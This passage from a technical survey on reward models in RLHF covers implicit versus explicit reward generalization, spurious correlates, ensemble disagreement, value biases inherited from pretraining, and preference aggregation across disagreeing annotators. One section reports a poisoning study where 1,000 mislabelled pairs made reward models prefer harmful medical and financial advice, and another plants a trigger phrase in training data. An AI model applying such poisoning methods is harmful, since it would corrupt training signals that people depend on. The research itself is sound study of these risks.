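$$\Delta r = \eta\, g\; h \cdot (h_c - h_r).$$

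The reward of a response with representation $h$ rises if $h$ resembles the chosen response's representation more than the rejected one's. Suppose an annotator prefers the answer "Yes" to "No", and their representations are $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$. If "Sure" and "Nope", which are not in the data, have representations $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(-0.8, 0.6)$, the reward of "Sure" rises by $1.6\,\eta g$ and that of "Nope" falls by the same amount.

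In an implicit model, the output layer has a separate row of weights $U_a$ for each token $a$. When every response is a single token, the difference between the log-probabilities of tokens $a$ and $b$ is $(U_a - U_b) \cdot h$, where $h$ now represents the prompt. Training on "Yes" and "No" changes only the rows for those two tokens. The rewards of "Sure" and "Nope" start equal and stay equal, however long training continues. This model is linear too, but each token has its own weights, so the weights of unseen tokens are free directions.

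Razin and colleagues prove that this holds generally when responses are single tokens and the model's body is frozen. On pairs of unseen tokens, the implicit model's accuracy stays at 50%. The explicit model eventually ranks a pair correctly whenever a particular separating line fitted to the training representations does.

In longer responses, the effect can reverse. The probabilities of all tokens at each position sum to 1, so making one word more likely takes probability from its alternatives, including its synonyms. To test this, Razin and colleagues trained four small models on prompts asking whether they agreed with a statement. The four chosen responses expressed agreement and the four rejected ones disagreement. Both kinds of reward model learned the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were right every time and the implicit ones about 2% of the time,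 much worse than guessing.

### Is the trouble that implicit models must also write?

Another explanation that had seemed natural was that an implicit reward model might have to learn to write good responses, since it raises their probability. Writing good responses is often harder than recognising them.

Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no fast method is known for finding one in general. They trained both kinds of reward model from Pythia-1B, an open model with one billion parameters, to prefer correct routes to incorrect ones. On new networks, the explicit model was right 98.0% of the time and the implicit one 99.3%, but the implicit model produced no correct routes when prompted to write them.

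An implicit reward model can score every correct response at least $m$ above every incorrect one even if training raises the total probability of correct responses by a factor of no more than $e^{m/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$ and a margin of 3, that factor is about 20. If the reference model writes a correct response once in a billion attempts, the trained model may still write one only about once in 50 million.

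### Six language models

Razin and colleagues ran a larger comparison on six models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with one to eight billion parameters. They trained one set of reward models on UltraFeedback, which covers general conversation, and another on RewardMATH, a dataset of mathematical solutions. This time, they trained the whole network. The table gives the average accuracy on held-out pairs.

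| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Conversation | Same meaning, new wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Conversation | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another source | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Conversation and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

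For the second row, GPT-4.1 paraphrased the responses or translated them into French or Spanish. The explicit models did better on these responses, as the theory predicts, and also on new responses of the same kind as the training data. The most striking result is in the fifth row, where the implicit models did little better than guessing on problems of a familiar type.

The third row shows the reverse. Implicit models trained on conversation were about ten points better at judging mathematics and code. The theory does not explain this lead, and Razin and colleagues do not determine its cause. In the last row, both kinds of model scored close to chance, so neither had learned much from mathematics that applied elsewhere.

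Explicit models also lost nearly nine points when only the wording or language changed. Their hidden representations contain meaning, but evidently not meaning alone.

### Pairs that differ in one respect

If the free directions come from features that always change together, developers can try to collect pairs in which fewer features change. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called CLAIR, in which Llama 3 8B writes an answer and GPT-4 Turbo improves it with as few changes as possible. The revision is used as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one.

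The chosen and rejected responses in the revised pairs shared 43% of their tokens on average, compared with 39% when Llama wrote both and a judge picked the better, and 18% when the responses came from other models. With 32,000 prompts in each case, the revised pairs produced the best language model. They also did better than pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen response from scratch, so the gain wasn't due only to a stronger writer.

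Minimal revision doesn't isolate a single cause, because the instructions asked GPT-4 Turbo to improve clarity, correctness and engagement, and these three still tend to rise together. In the paper's example, the revision corrects a miscount of restaurants and adds a sentence about Paris as a culinary capital, which makes the chosen response both more accurate and wordier. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained a language model directly on the pairs, so we don't know how much a separate reward model would benefit.

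### A theorem about causes and companions

Another approach leaves the pairs as they are and tries to separate the features inside the network. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides the hidden representation into two parts. $z^c$ is meant to contain whatever causes people to prefer a response, and $z^{nc}$ the features that accompany those causes, such as length or stock phrases. The reward head receives only $z^c$.

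The paper proves that such a separation is identifiable under certain conditions. The data must come from several environments, for example different websites or groups of writers, and the environments may differ only in how the companions behave. The reward must depend on $z^c$ alone, and the text's representation must determine both parts. The theorem then makes three further assumptions:

- The environments vary enough that any event that depends on the companions has a different probability in at least two of them.
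- The learned representation has the same distribution in every environment.
- The learned representation contains everything needed to predict the reward, and the true $z^c$ contains nothing more than that.

The learned representation therefore equals the true $z^c$ up to a relabelling that loses no information. If it depended on a companion such as length, its distribution would differ between some environments, which would violate the second assumption. It must therefore be a function of $z^c$ alone. That function can't merge two values of $z^c$. If it did, the merged version would still predict the reward, so $z^c$ would have contained something unnecessary.

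The first assumption is much stronger than it sounds. Suppose answers average 200 words on one website and 300 on another, with the same symmetric spread. A feature that records whether an answer has between 200 and 300 words is equally common on both, so it passes the invariance test even though it depends only on length. It might fail if a third website were added, but if the companion varies continuously, some other feature that depends only on the companion will pass for any finite number of environments.

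The training method also doesn't enforce the second assumption. It uses ordinary preference pairs, with no record of which environment each came from. It replaces the invariance requirement with an adversary, a small network trained to predict people's preferences from $z^{nc}$, while the rest of the network is trained to make it fail. This removes from $z^{nc}$ anything that predicts preferences, including length if longer answers usually win. Another part of the loss requires $z^c$ and $z^{nc}$ together to preserve the original representation, which favors moving length into $z^c$, where the reward head can use it. The theorem therefore doesn't explain how the method performs.

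### What the tests of causal reward models measure

With Qwen 2.5 models of seven billion parameters, the method raised accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 83.0% to 85.6% for mathematics and from 59.7% to 62.3% for dialogue. On mathematics, the average reward also varied less with answer length than it did under two methods designed to control for length.

In another test, Yang and colleagues deliberately correlated a phrase with preference by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, they added it to 30% of both. A standard reward model lost 11.4 percentage points of accuracy on test pairs from the same datasets, while the new method lost 1.7. An earlier method that only limits how much information reaches the reward head lost 4.0, so most of the protection may come from that limit.

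This test poses a different problem from the one with quality and length. The planted data contain many pairs in which both responses have the phrase or neither does, so the data determine the phrase's weight. When only one response has the phrase, that response wins 94% of the time. A standard model that rewards the phrase has therefore learned the data correctly, and more data of the same kind would only confirm it. Developers need a reason from outside the comparisons to decide that the phrase shouldn't count.

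Yang and colleagues also edited mathematical solutions, changing only the final answer. When the edit made a correct answer wrong, the reward fell in 65% of cases with the standard model and 86% with the new method. It fell in only 29% with the method that only limits information, even though that method had resisted the planted phrase fairly well. So a reward model that doesn't rely on a companion may still fail to respond to the cause.

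Edits like these could also serve as training data. The two versions hardly differ in length or style, so judgments of which is better, from people or from a program that checks the answer, would help determine weights that ordinary comparisons leave undetermined.

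## Do reward models trained on the same data agree?

When reward models trained on the same comparisons give different scores, the comparisons did not fully determine those scores. Something else must also have affected them, such as the random numbers that training starts from or the language model each was built from.

Agreement is weaker evidence. In the earlier example where the better answer was always longer, all runs starting from zero weights would have agreed on how to weigh quality and length, even though the data did not determine this.

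### Twenty-five reward models with equal accuracy

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, ran an early large test at Google. They pretrained five copies of T5, an older Google language model, varying only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of text the model reads. They then trained five reward models from each copy, again varying only the seed, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The largest had three billion parameters.

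On held-out pairs like those in the training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size they averaged 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts and 69.2% on helpful dialogue, with a standard deviation below one percentage point. But two models that are each right on 70% of the pairs could still disagree on as many as 60% of them, because they could be wrong on different pairs.

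The differences became visible when the reward models were used to choose among new responses. In best-of-16 sampling, two models with different pretraining seeds chose different responses more than half the time, on both tasks and at every size. (Random choices would differ 94% of the time.) Each model scored the responses it chose higher than the other models did, and the models with a different pretraining seed scored them lowest. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a language model against one of the reward models, the 25 reward models disagreed more about how to rank the language model's responses, especially when the penalty for moving away from the reference model was weak.

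They call this underspecification, meaning that the training procedure gives reliable results on familiar data but variable results elsewhere. Some of the disagreement in scores could have come from the free constant for each prompt. To reduce this, they added a small multiple of $(r(x,y_c) + r(x,y_r))^2$ to the loss, which pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

### Ten heads on one network

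Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, looked for disagreement among ten reward models that shared a body. They partly trained a reward model from Gemma 2B on about 50,000 pairs, froze its body, attached nine more scalar heads and trained all ten together.

They then scored the preferred responses in RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models. The variance of each response's ten scores ranged from about 3 to 14. This is a wide spread, since a variance of 4 means a standard deviation of 2, and a gap of 2 corresponds to an 88% preference rate under the Bradley-Terry formula.

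If the heads differed only by constants, they would all give the same gap between the preferred and the rejected response. Banerjee and colleagues found that the gaps also varied substantially, so the heads differ by more than constants. The heads could still differ in scale. If one head's scores were exactly twice another's, their gaps would differ on every pair, yet both would rank all responses in the same order.

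The ten heads also used the same features and trained on the same pairs in the same order, so only their starting weights could make them differ. With the experiment's learning rate and number of steps, each weight could move by only about 0.01 to 0.02, which is roughly the size of typical random starting weights. Much of the spread may therefore remain from initialization, and longer training might have removed it. The T5 experiment is better evidence of how much the data leave undetermined, because the bodies of its models differed too.

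### What ensembles can and can't catch

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, for example by averaging them, in the hope that their errors differ. Eisenstein and colleagues used ensembles of five to select summaries by best-of-N sampling, then used a larger reward model to compare the selected summaries with ordinary samples from the same language model. Summaries selected by a single reward model won 85.3% of these comparisons, compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared a pretraining seed and 90% for ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds. Using different pretraining seeds is much more expensive because it requires pretraining five language models.

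The size of the disagreement is also useful in training. Banerjee and colleagues trained GPT-2 with a stronger penalty on responses where their ten reward heads disagreed. In 80 training runs, 5% ended up worse than the reference model, compared with 29% under the ordinary penalty. The average reward was about the same.

Neither method helps when all the members make the same mistake. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were formatted as lists. After reinforcement learning, about half of the language model's responses were lists, both with the ensemble and with three of its five members. Summaries doubled in length when the language model was trained against an ensemble. The members had all extended, in the same direction, a pattern that was weak in the data or that Eisenstein and colleagues couldn't find there at all. Members of an ensemble can therefore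 agree on a score that the comparisons didn't determine.

### Scoring every token in the vocabulary

These experiments measured how much reward models disagree, but revealed little about what they disagree on. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) examined this directly by asking "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and having a reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the complete answer. This exhaustive token search fills in one row of the reward matrix, with about 128,000 cells for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma 2.

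They did this for ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, nearly all from the top twenty on RewardBench. Two models from the same developer gave quite different results. The one built on Gemma ranked variants of "love" highest, along with "wonder" and "hope", and ranked violent words and slurs lowest. The one built on Llama ranked "freedom" first, and its lowest-ranked items were mostly fragments of code.

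Christian and colleagues compared reward models with people using data from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. It had collected 1.8 million choices about roughly 7,500 people, objects and ideas. The average rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) between two reward models on these items was 0.55, so they put about 78% of pairs in the same order. Between a reward model and the website it was 0.29, or about 65% of pairs. Five of the ten models ranked "Unconditional love" first, one ranked "Sports bra" first and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The website's visitors ranked "Universe" first. They were volunteers and not a representative sample, so the disagreement among the models is more informative than their disagreement with the website.

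Changing "greatest" to "best" hardly affected the scores. Asking for the worst thing ever did not simply reverse the scores, because many tokens, such as code fragments, are bad answers to both questions, and a few evasive ones, such as "depends", scored well on both. The models separated positive words from each other more finely when the question was positive. When it was negative, they separated negative words more finely on average, though only five of the ten models showed this pattern.

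Common words tended to score higher than rare ones in all ten models for "best" and in seven for "worst". Common words are also more positive on average, and after Christian and colleagues controlled for that, the effect remained in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". They suspect the effect comes from pretraining, where a language model learns to give common words high probabilities. If so, part of the reward measures how expected a word is, which the penalty in RLHF already takes into account.

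The most worrying result is that several models gave some of their lowest scores to ordinary terms for racial, religious and sexual minorities. "Black people" ranked around 200th on the website but averaged about 6,600th across the models. In one small Gemma-based model, a term for a religious group was among the lowest-scoring short answers both to a question about the greatest thing and to one about the worst, so the model seems to penalise the term regardless of the question.

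Christian and colleagues suggest that such terms appear in the training data mostly in harmful responses, which annotators rejected. They did not check this in the data. If nearly every compared response that names a group is also hostile to it, we can't tell from the comparisons whether annotators disliked the hostility or the mention of the group.

Annotators mostly compare whole paragraphs, so a one-word answer is an unusual input for a reward model. That makes the method good at showing what determines scores where training data is sparse, but a low score for a single word doesn't show that a reward model would penalise a thoughtful paragraph containing it. Christian and colleagues also searched for high- and low-scoring answers of several tokens, using an algorithm that swaps one token at a time, and found similar patterns. They ran this search on only one model, with two billion parameters,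 and many of the answers it found were ungrammatical.

### Freedom or love

The contrast between "freedom" and "love" was systematic. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, measured it with a dictionary that psychologists built to study two broad kinds of value: agency, which concerns a person's own goals (words such as "success" and "ability"), and communion, which concerns relationships (words such as "family" and "friends").

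They scored these words in ten reward models on 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. For the best thing, models built on Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than models built on Gemma did. For the worst thing, both differences reversed. The differences were moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. The Llama models still gave communion words high scores. On average, their ten highest-scoring tokens included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, compared with 5 and 0 for the Gemma models.

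A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less clear results. Llama-based models ranked authority words higher and Gemma-based models ranked loyalty and sanctity words higher, both as answers to what is best and as answers to what is worst. A reward model that scores loyalty words highly as the best thing should not also score them highly as the worst, so these differences may reflect a general preference for certain words.

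The ten models came from several developers and differed in size, so the base model wasn't the only possible cause. Christian and colleagues therefore examined Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B as they were before reward-model training. The probabilities they gave to the same words showed the same split, even in the versions that had only been pretrained.

They also treated Llama as if training had produced it from Gemma, and calculated each token's implicit reward $\ln(q/p)$, where $p$ is its probability under Gemma and $q$ its probability under Llama. Very rare tokens distort this measure. A token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million has a log-ratio of 6.9, while one that rises from 1% to 60% has only 4.1. So they weighted the log-ratio by the average probability:

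$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)\,\ln\frac{q}{p}.$$

The first token now scores almost zero and the second about 1.25. Of the roughly 85,000 tokens that both models share, "Freedom" scored highest as the greatest thing ever, and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model. The models ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap between the two words tended to grow with model size.

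### How much preference data removes the difference?

To see whether training on comparisons would remove the split, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the same two small models, with identical data and settings. In one experiment they used about 77,000 pairs from Skywork. The gap between the Llama- and Gemma-based models was widest at the first checkpoint, narrowed for roughly the first third of training, and then stayed about the same without closing.

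They then varied the amount of data, using 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from a second collection. More data narrowed the gap, while the source of the pairs made little difference. It took about 100,000 pairs to bring the Llama- and Gemma-based models close together. Models built on Qwen 2.5 3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma ones, and they remained distant from both other groups at 106,000 pairs.

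Two reward models from another group still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. However, their training deliberately preserved the language model's ability to write, which may also have preserved its preferences. Christian and colleagues used LoRA in their own runs, which also limits how far a model can move from its starting point. Their larger datasets also meant more training steps, so the runs don't fully separate the effect of more data from that of more training. The figure of 100,000 pairs therefore applies to these small models and this method. Training all the weights might take fewer pairs, and a value that rarely comes up in the comparisons might need many more.

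Neither "freedom" nor "love" can be called a wrong answer, and the comparisons contain little evidence about which is better. When the evidence is this thin, the base model's existing tendencies largely determine the score. A developer who picks a base model for its benchmark results therefore also picks some of the reward model's values. We don't know whether this holds for the reward models inside the leading companies, since all the models tested were open and most were small.

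### What a thousand harmful preferences can change

Another way to study how a reward model scores responses its training data doesn't cover is to train it on new comparisons about one narrow subject and measure how its scores change on other subjects. Researchers found in 2025 that training a language model to write insecure code could make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) looked for this effect in reward models.

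The researchers started from two recent open reward models with eight billion parameters, one based on Llama and one on Qwen, whose developers had trained them on 26 million pairs of answers. They added 1,000 pairs of answers to medical or financial questions. Each pair had one sound answer and one plausible but harmful answer of similar length, with the harmful one labelled as preferred. As a control, they trained on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the more polite one was preferred. A different language model wrote the test pairs, so that the reward models couldn't rely on the style of the training pairs.

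The table shows how often the Llama-based model scored the harmful answer higher. The first row averages over the kinds of advice not in the training pairs, such as legal advice, sport and home safety. The other rows come from a set of general questions that researchers use to test language models for emergent misalignment.

| Test pairs | Before | Politeness | Medical harm | Financial harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
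| Advice on other subjects | 0% | 8% | 86% | 97% |
| Trouble with a husband | 0% | 0% | 69% | 90% |
| Making a quick buck | 0% | 0% | 21% | 68% |
| Being ruler of the world | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% |
| Historical figures | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| All eight general questions | 0.5% | 0.1% | 17% | 37% |

The Qwen-based model gave similar results, with 24% and 51% on the general questions. The preference for harm spread almost completely to other kinds of advice that the new pairs didn't cover, but much less to questions that don't ask for advice. The reward model seems to have learned something like "prefer the reassuring bad advice" and applied it more strongly to new prompts that were more like the training prompts.

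Results on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, also suggest that the Llama-based model learned something narrower than a general preference for harmful responses. Its overall score fell by only about five points, from 83.8 to 79.0 after training on the financial pairs and 78.5 after the medical ones. Its safety score fell from 96.3 to 89.8 and 85.3, so it still recognised most unsafe responses. A developer who checked only the overall score would have judged either altered model to be good, and better than the unaltered Qwen-based one.

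Puri and Prakash also trained the underlying language models on the same pairs, and the effect was weaker. After DPO, the Llama model gave the harmful answer the higher probability in about 70% of test pairs, up from 25%, and the Qwen model did so in about 30%, up from 22.5%. These figures compare length-adjusted probabilities, not the log-ratios that DPO trains, so they partly reflect the preferences the models had before training and aren't directly comparable with the reward models' results.

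Surprisingly, extra training on 1,000 pairs could undo what the model had learned from 26 million, and the scores suggest how. Before the extra training, sound answers in the test pairs averaged about 30 and harmful ones about −7. Afterward, the averages were about 0 and −3 with the politeness pairs, and about 0 and 3 with the medical pairs. Most of the original gap therefore vanished even when the new pairs had nothing to do with harm, and a small further change was then enough to reverse the order. The scalar head hardly changed, but training had altered the body so that sound and harmful answers had nearly the same representation at the last token.

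Puri and Prakash attribute the loss of the gap to narrow training in general, because the politeness pairs caused it too. A term in their loss that pulls scores towards zero could also be responsible. If it has the usual form, 0.01 times the squared sum of a pair's two scores, then for two sound answers that both score 30 it pulls on each score with a strength of 1.2, while the pull from the preference loss never exceeds 1. Repeating the experiment without this term would show whether the 1,000 pairs can reverse a reward model's preferences on their own.

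## What can a single reward function learn from people who disagree?

Suppose half of the annotators prefer a blunt answer to a diplomatic one, with a reward gap of +2, and the other half prefer the diplomatic answer, with a gap of −2. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the first group chooses the blunt answer 88% of the time and the second group chooses it 12% of the time. Developers usually pool the annotators' choices, so the blunt answer wins 50% of the comparisons. A reward model fitted to this rate gives the two answers equal scores, just as it would if every annotator found them equally good. Training on these scores doesn't push a language model towards either answer, although every annotator clearly prefers one.

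The identifiability results in earlier sections assumed that all the verdicts came from one reward function. When they come from several, usually no single reward function can reproduce all the pooled preference rates. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves that minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss then finds a reward function whose preference rates are closest to the pooled ones in Kullback-Leibler divergence.

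### The fitted ranking is a Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that this compromise ranks responses by their Borda counts if annotators compare all pairs equally often and the reward model can give each response any score. The Borda count is a voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates and a candidate earns a point for every rival ranked below it. For a response, it amounts to the average rate at which that response wins against the others.

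The reason is visible in the loss. Let $p(a,b)$ be the pooled rate at which annotators prefer response $a$ to response $b$, and let $D(b)$ be the probability that $b$ is drawn for a comparison. Setting the derivative of the average loss with respect to $r(a)$ to zero gives

$$\sum_b D(b)\,\sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_b D(b)\,p(a,b).$$

The right side is the Borda count of $a$, and the left side is the Borda count that the fitted rewards predict. The left side depends on $a$ only through $r(a)$ and increases with $r(a)$, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward.

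This ranking can contradict the majority's preference. Suppose annotators make no errors, 51% of them rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 49% rank them B, C, A. A wins 51% of its comparisons with each of the others. B wins only 49% against A but every comparison with C, so its average is 74.5% and it ranks first in the fit. This may be a sensible outcome, since everyone ranks B first or second. But this method also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, a known weakness of the Borda count that Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the 51% pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 49% and A would come first.

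The fitted reward can also rank answers differently from the average reward. In an example from the same paper, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, while the others need the information badly. Say 80% of students have a gap of −1 for an answer that mentions the grant, and 20% have a gap of +6. The average gap is +0.4, but the pooled preference rate for mentioning the grant is 41%, so the fitted reward is higher for the answer that leaves it out.

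Fitting the pooled comparisons differently would not fix this in general. If every student had a gap of −0.34, the pooled rate would also be 41%, but leaving the grant out would be right. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any method for turning pooled comparisons into a reward function ranks average rewards incorrectly for some population. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) similarly argue in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that methods built on a single preference model may not satisfy users even on average.

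### Why the choice of sampled responses matters

The Borda count averages over the responses that developers sampled, so changing the sample can change the ranking, even with unlimited verdicts. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two types of user in equal numbers.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
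| Reward for type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Response 2 wins 50.2% of its comparisons with response 1. But response 1 wins 57% of its comparisons with response 3, while response 2 wins only 52%, so response 1 gains on response 2 as response 3 becomes more common. If responses 1 and 2 are equally common, raising the share of response 3 from 2% to 4% of the sample moves response 1 into first place.

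That example is finely balanced, but Shirali and colleagues found the same effect in survey data. The Pew Research Center had asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four answers from "very likely" to "not at all likely". Shirali and colleagues treated the four answers as responses and estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. Under equal sampling, the Borda count ranked the third answer first, while the average reward was highest for "not at all likely". Shifting a fifth of the sampling probability changed which answer the Borda count ranked first.

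Near-duplicates can distort a reward model in the same way. A language model often writes many versions of one answer, and each version counts as a separate opponent in the average. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) calls a method robust if adding a response very similar to an existing one hardly changes the rewards. Standard Bradley-Terry training isn't robust in this sense. A weighted version of the loss is robust if similar responses have similar preference rates, according to the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026).

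None of this arises when a single reward function reproduces all the pooled rates, because the best fit is then the same for any sample that links the responses. But a perfect fit doesn't mean that people agree. Another example from Shirali and colleagues has three equal groups of readers: one strongly favours long summaries, one strongly favours short ones, and one slightly prefers medium length.

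| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second group | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third group | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries win 50.3% of comparisons with either short or long ones, and short and long ones tie. A reward function that scores medium summaries 0.013 above the other two fits these rates exactly, so the pooled data show no sign of a problem. Yet this function ranks medium first even though medium has the lowest average reward across people. A gap of 0.013 would hardly affect training, so the larger practical loss is that all three lengths look equally good.

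### Can pooled pairs reveal the groups?

Since a single reward function can hide disagreement, we could fit one for each group and estimate how large the groups are. *Position: Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment*, a position paper from ICML 2026, argues that when groups have conflicting preferences, no number of comparisons pooled across groups can determine both the sizes of the groups and what each group prefers.

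Groups with exactly opposite preferences show why. Suppose 70% of annotators have a gap of $g$ on some pair and 30% have a gap of $-g$. Because $\sigma(-g) = 1 - \sigma(g)$, the pooled rate is

$$0.7\,\sigma(g) + 0.3\,\sigma(-g) = 0.4\,\sigma(g) + 0.3 .$$

Now suppose that 40% have a gap of $g$ and the other 60% are indifferent and choose at random. The pooled rate is $0.4\,\sigma(g) + 0.6 \times 0.5$, the same as before. With $g = 2$, both populations prefer the first response 65% of the time. The rates match for every $g$, and therefore for every pair of responses, so even unlimited comparisons can't distinguish a population with a large dissenting minority from one in which most people don't care. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies the general question of whether split verdicts come from lasting differences between people, from ties that a forced choice conceals, or from both.

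The position paper supports its claim with two simulations of two groups with opposing preferences over five attributes. In one, when the conflict was strong, a single Bradley-Terry model ended up with weights close to zero. Its mean squared error was 0.008 for the pooled preference rates but 0.06 to 0.07 for the rates within each group, so its predictions were typically off by about 9 percentage points for the population and about 25 for either group. In the other simulation, the ratio of within-group error to pooled error rose from 1.08 to 4.32 as the groups' preferences moved further apart. These results show how badly one reward function can describe the groups, but not that the groups are unrecoverable, because the paper didn't try fitting two reward functions.

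An earlier theorem limits the claim. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, consider two groups of unknown size that each follow the Bradley-Terry formula. If annotators compare every pair among at least five responses, the pooled rates determine the groups' sizes and, up to a constant for each group, their rewards. Counting the unknowns suggests why five responses are needed. With $n$ responses, the unknowns are $n-1$ reward gaps for each group and one group size, or $2n-1$ in total. Four responses give 6 rates for 7 unknowns, and five give 10 rates for 9.

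The theorem allows exceptions, but they have probability zero if the rewards and group sizes are random draws from a continuous distribution. One exception is two groups with exactly opposite preferences, which can't be identified, as the example with 70% and 30% shows. Groups that disagree substantially without being exact opposites are identifiable in principle. The position paper's warning still seems right in practice, because preference datasets rarely include more than a few responses per prompt, real populations may contain more than two groups, and nearly opposite groups would be identifiable only from extremely precise rates.

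### What three-way choices add

Asking each annotator to pick the best of three responses can distinguish populations that pairwise comparisons can't. Suppose the 70% group gives A, B and C rewards of 2, 0 and −2, and the 30% group gives them −2, 0 and 2. With three options, the natural extension of the Bradley-Terry formula makes the probability of choosing a response proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its reward. Each group chooses B 12% of the time, because B is nobody's favourite. In the alternative population, where 60% are indifferent, annotators choose B 25% of the time, even though the pairwise rates are identical in the two populations.

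Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, bring a general result of this kind from econometrics to preference data. One three-way choice per person, from unlimited people, determines how preferences are distributed in the population under these conditions:

- Each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and choices follow the formula above.
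- People's weights are independent of the prompts and responses they see.
- The features of each option can take any value in some region around zero.
- Extreme weights are rare enough that the moments of the distribution (the averages of the weights' powers) determine it, as they do for a normal distribution.

Text can satisfy the third condition only approximately, because there are finitely many responses of any given length. The result also gives the distribution of preferences across people, but not any particular person's preferences. Pairs can reveal one person's weights, but that takes at least as many comparisons from that person as there are features, which would be thousands for a typical reward model.

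Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated people choosing between phrases from a personality questionnaire. Each person had one of three personality types, two of which were exact opposites and the third unrelated to them, and made a single choice. The paper's method, EM-DPO, alternates between estimating each person's type and training a language model for each type with DPO. The table shows how accurately each method predicts each type's choices.

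| Method | First type | Its opposite | Unrelated type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, one model | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, pairs | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, three-way choices | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| DPO with known types | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Three-way choices helped with the two opposite types, as the theory predicts, but accuracy stayed far below what was possible when the types were known. A three-way choice also carries more information than a two-way choice even without hidden groups, so the theorem may not explain the whole gain.

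*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for Thurstone-style models, in which people who like one response may be more likely to like another. It proves that best-of-three choices are enough to recover these correlations and that pairwise comparisons are not. Some developers already collect rankings, like those for InstructGPT, that contain many three-way choices, but they lose this information when they split the rankings into separate pairs and pool them.

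### Cycles and richer features

Groups can also disagree in a way that no set of scores can represent. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses the classic example, in which a third of people rank three responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, which is called a Condorcet cycle. Each rate of 2/3 implies a reward gap of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so the three gaps add up to 2.08, but the differences between three scores around a cycle must add up to zero. The best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

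Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, ask how such conflicts interact with the features a reward model uses. If two responses have identical features, the scalar head must give them the same score. Let $\bar p$ be the pooled rate for a pair, and let $\tilde p$ be the average pooled rate over all pairs that the features can't distinguish from it. The excess loss, meaning the loss beyond that of a model that predicts every pooled rate exactly, then splits into two parts:

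$$\text{excess loss} = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p \,\|\, \tilde p)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p \,\|\, \sigma(\text{gap}))\big].$$

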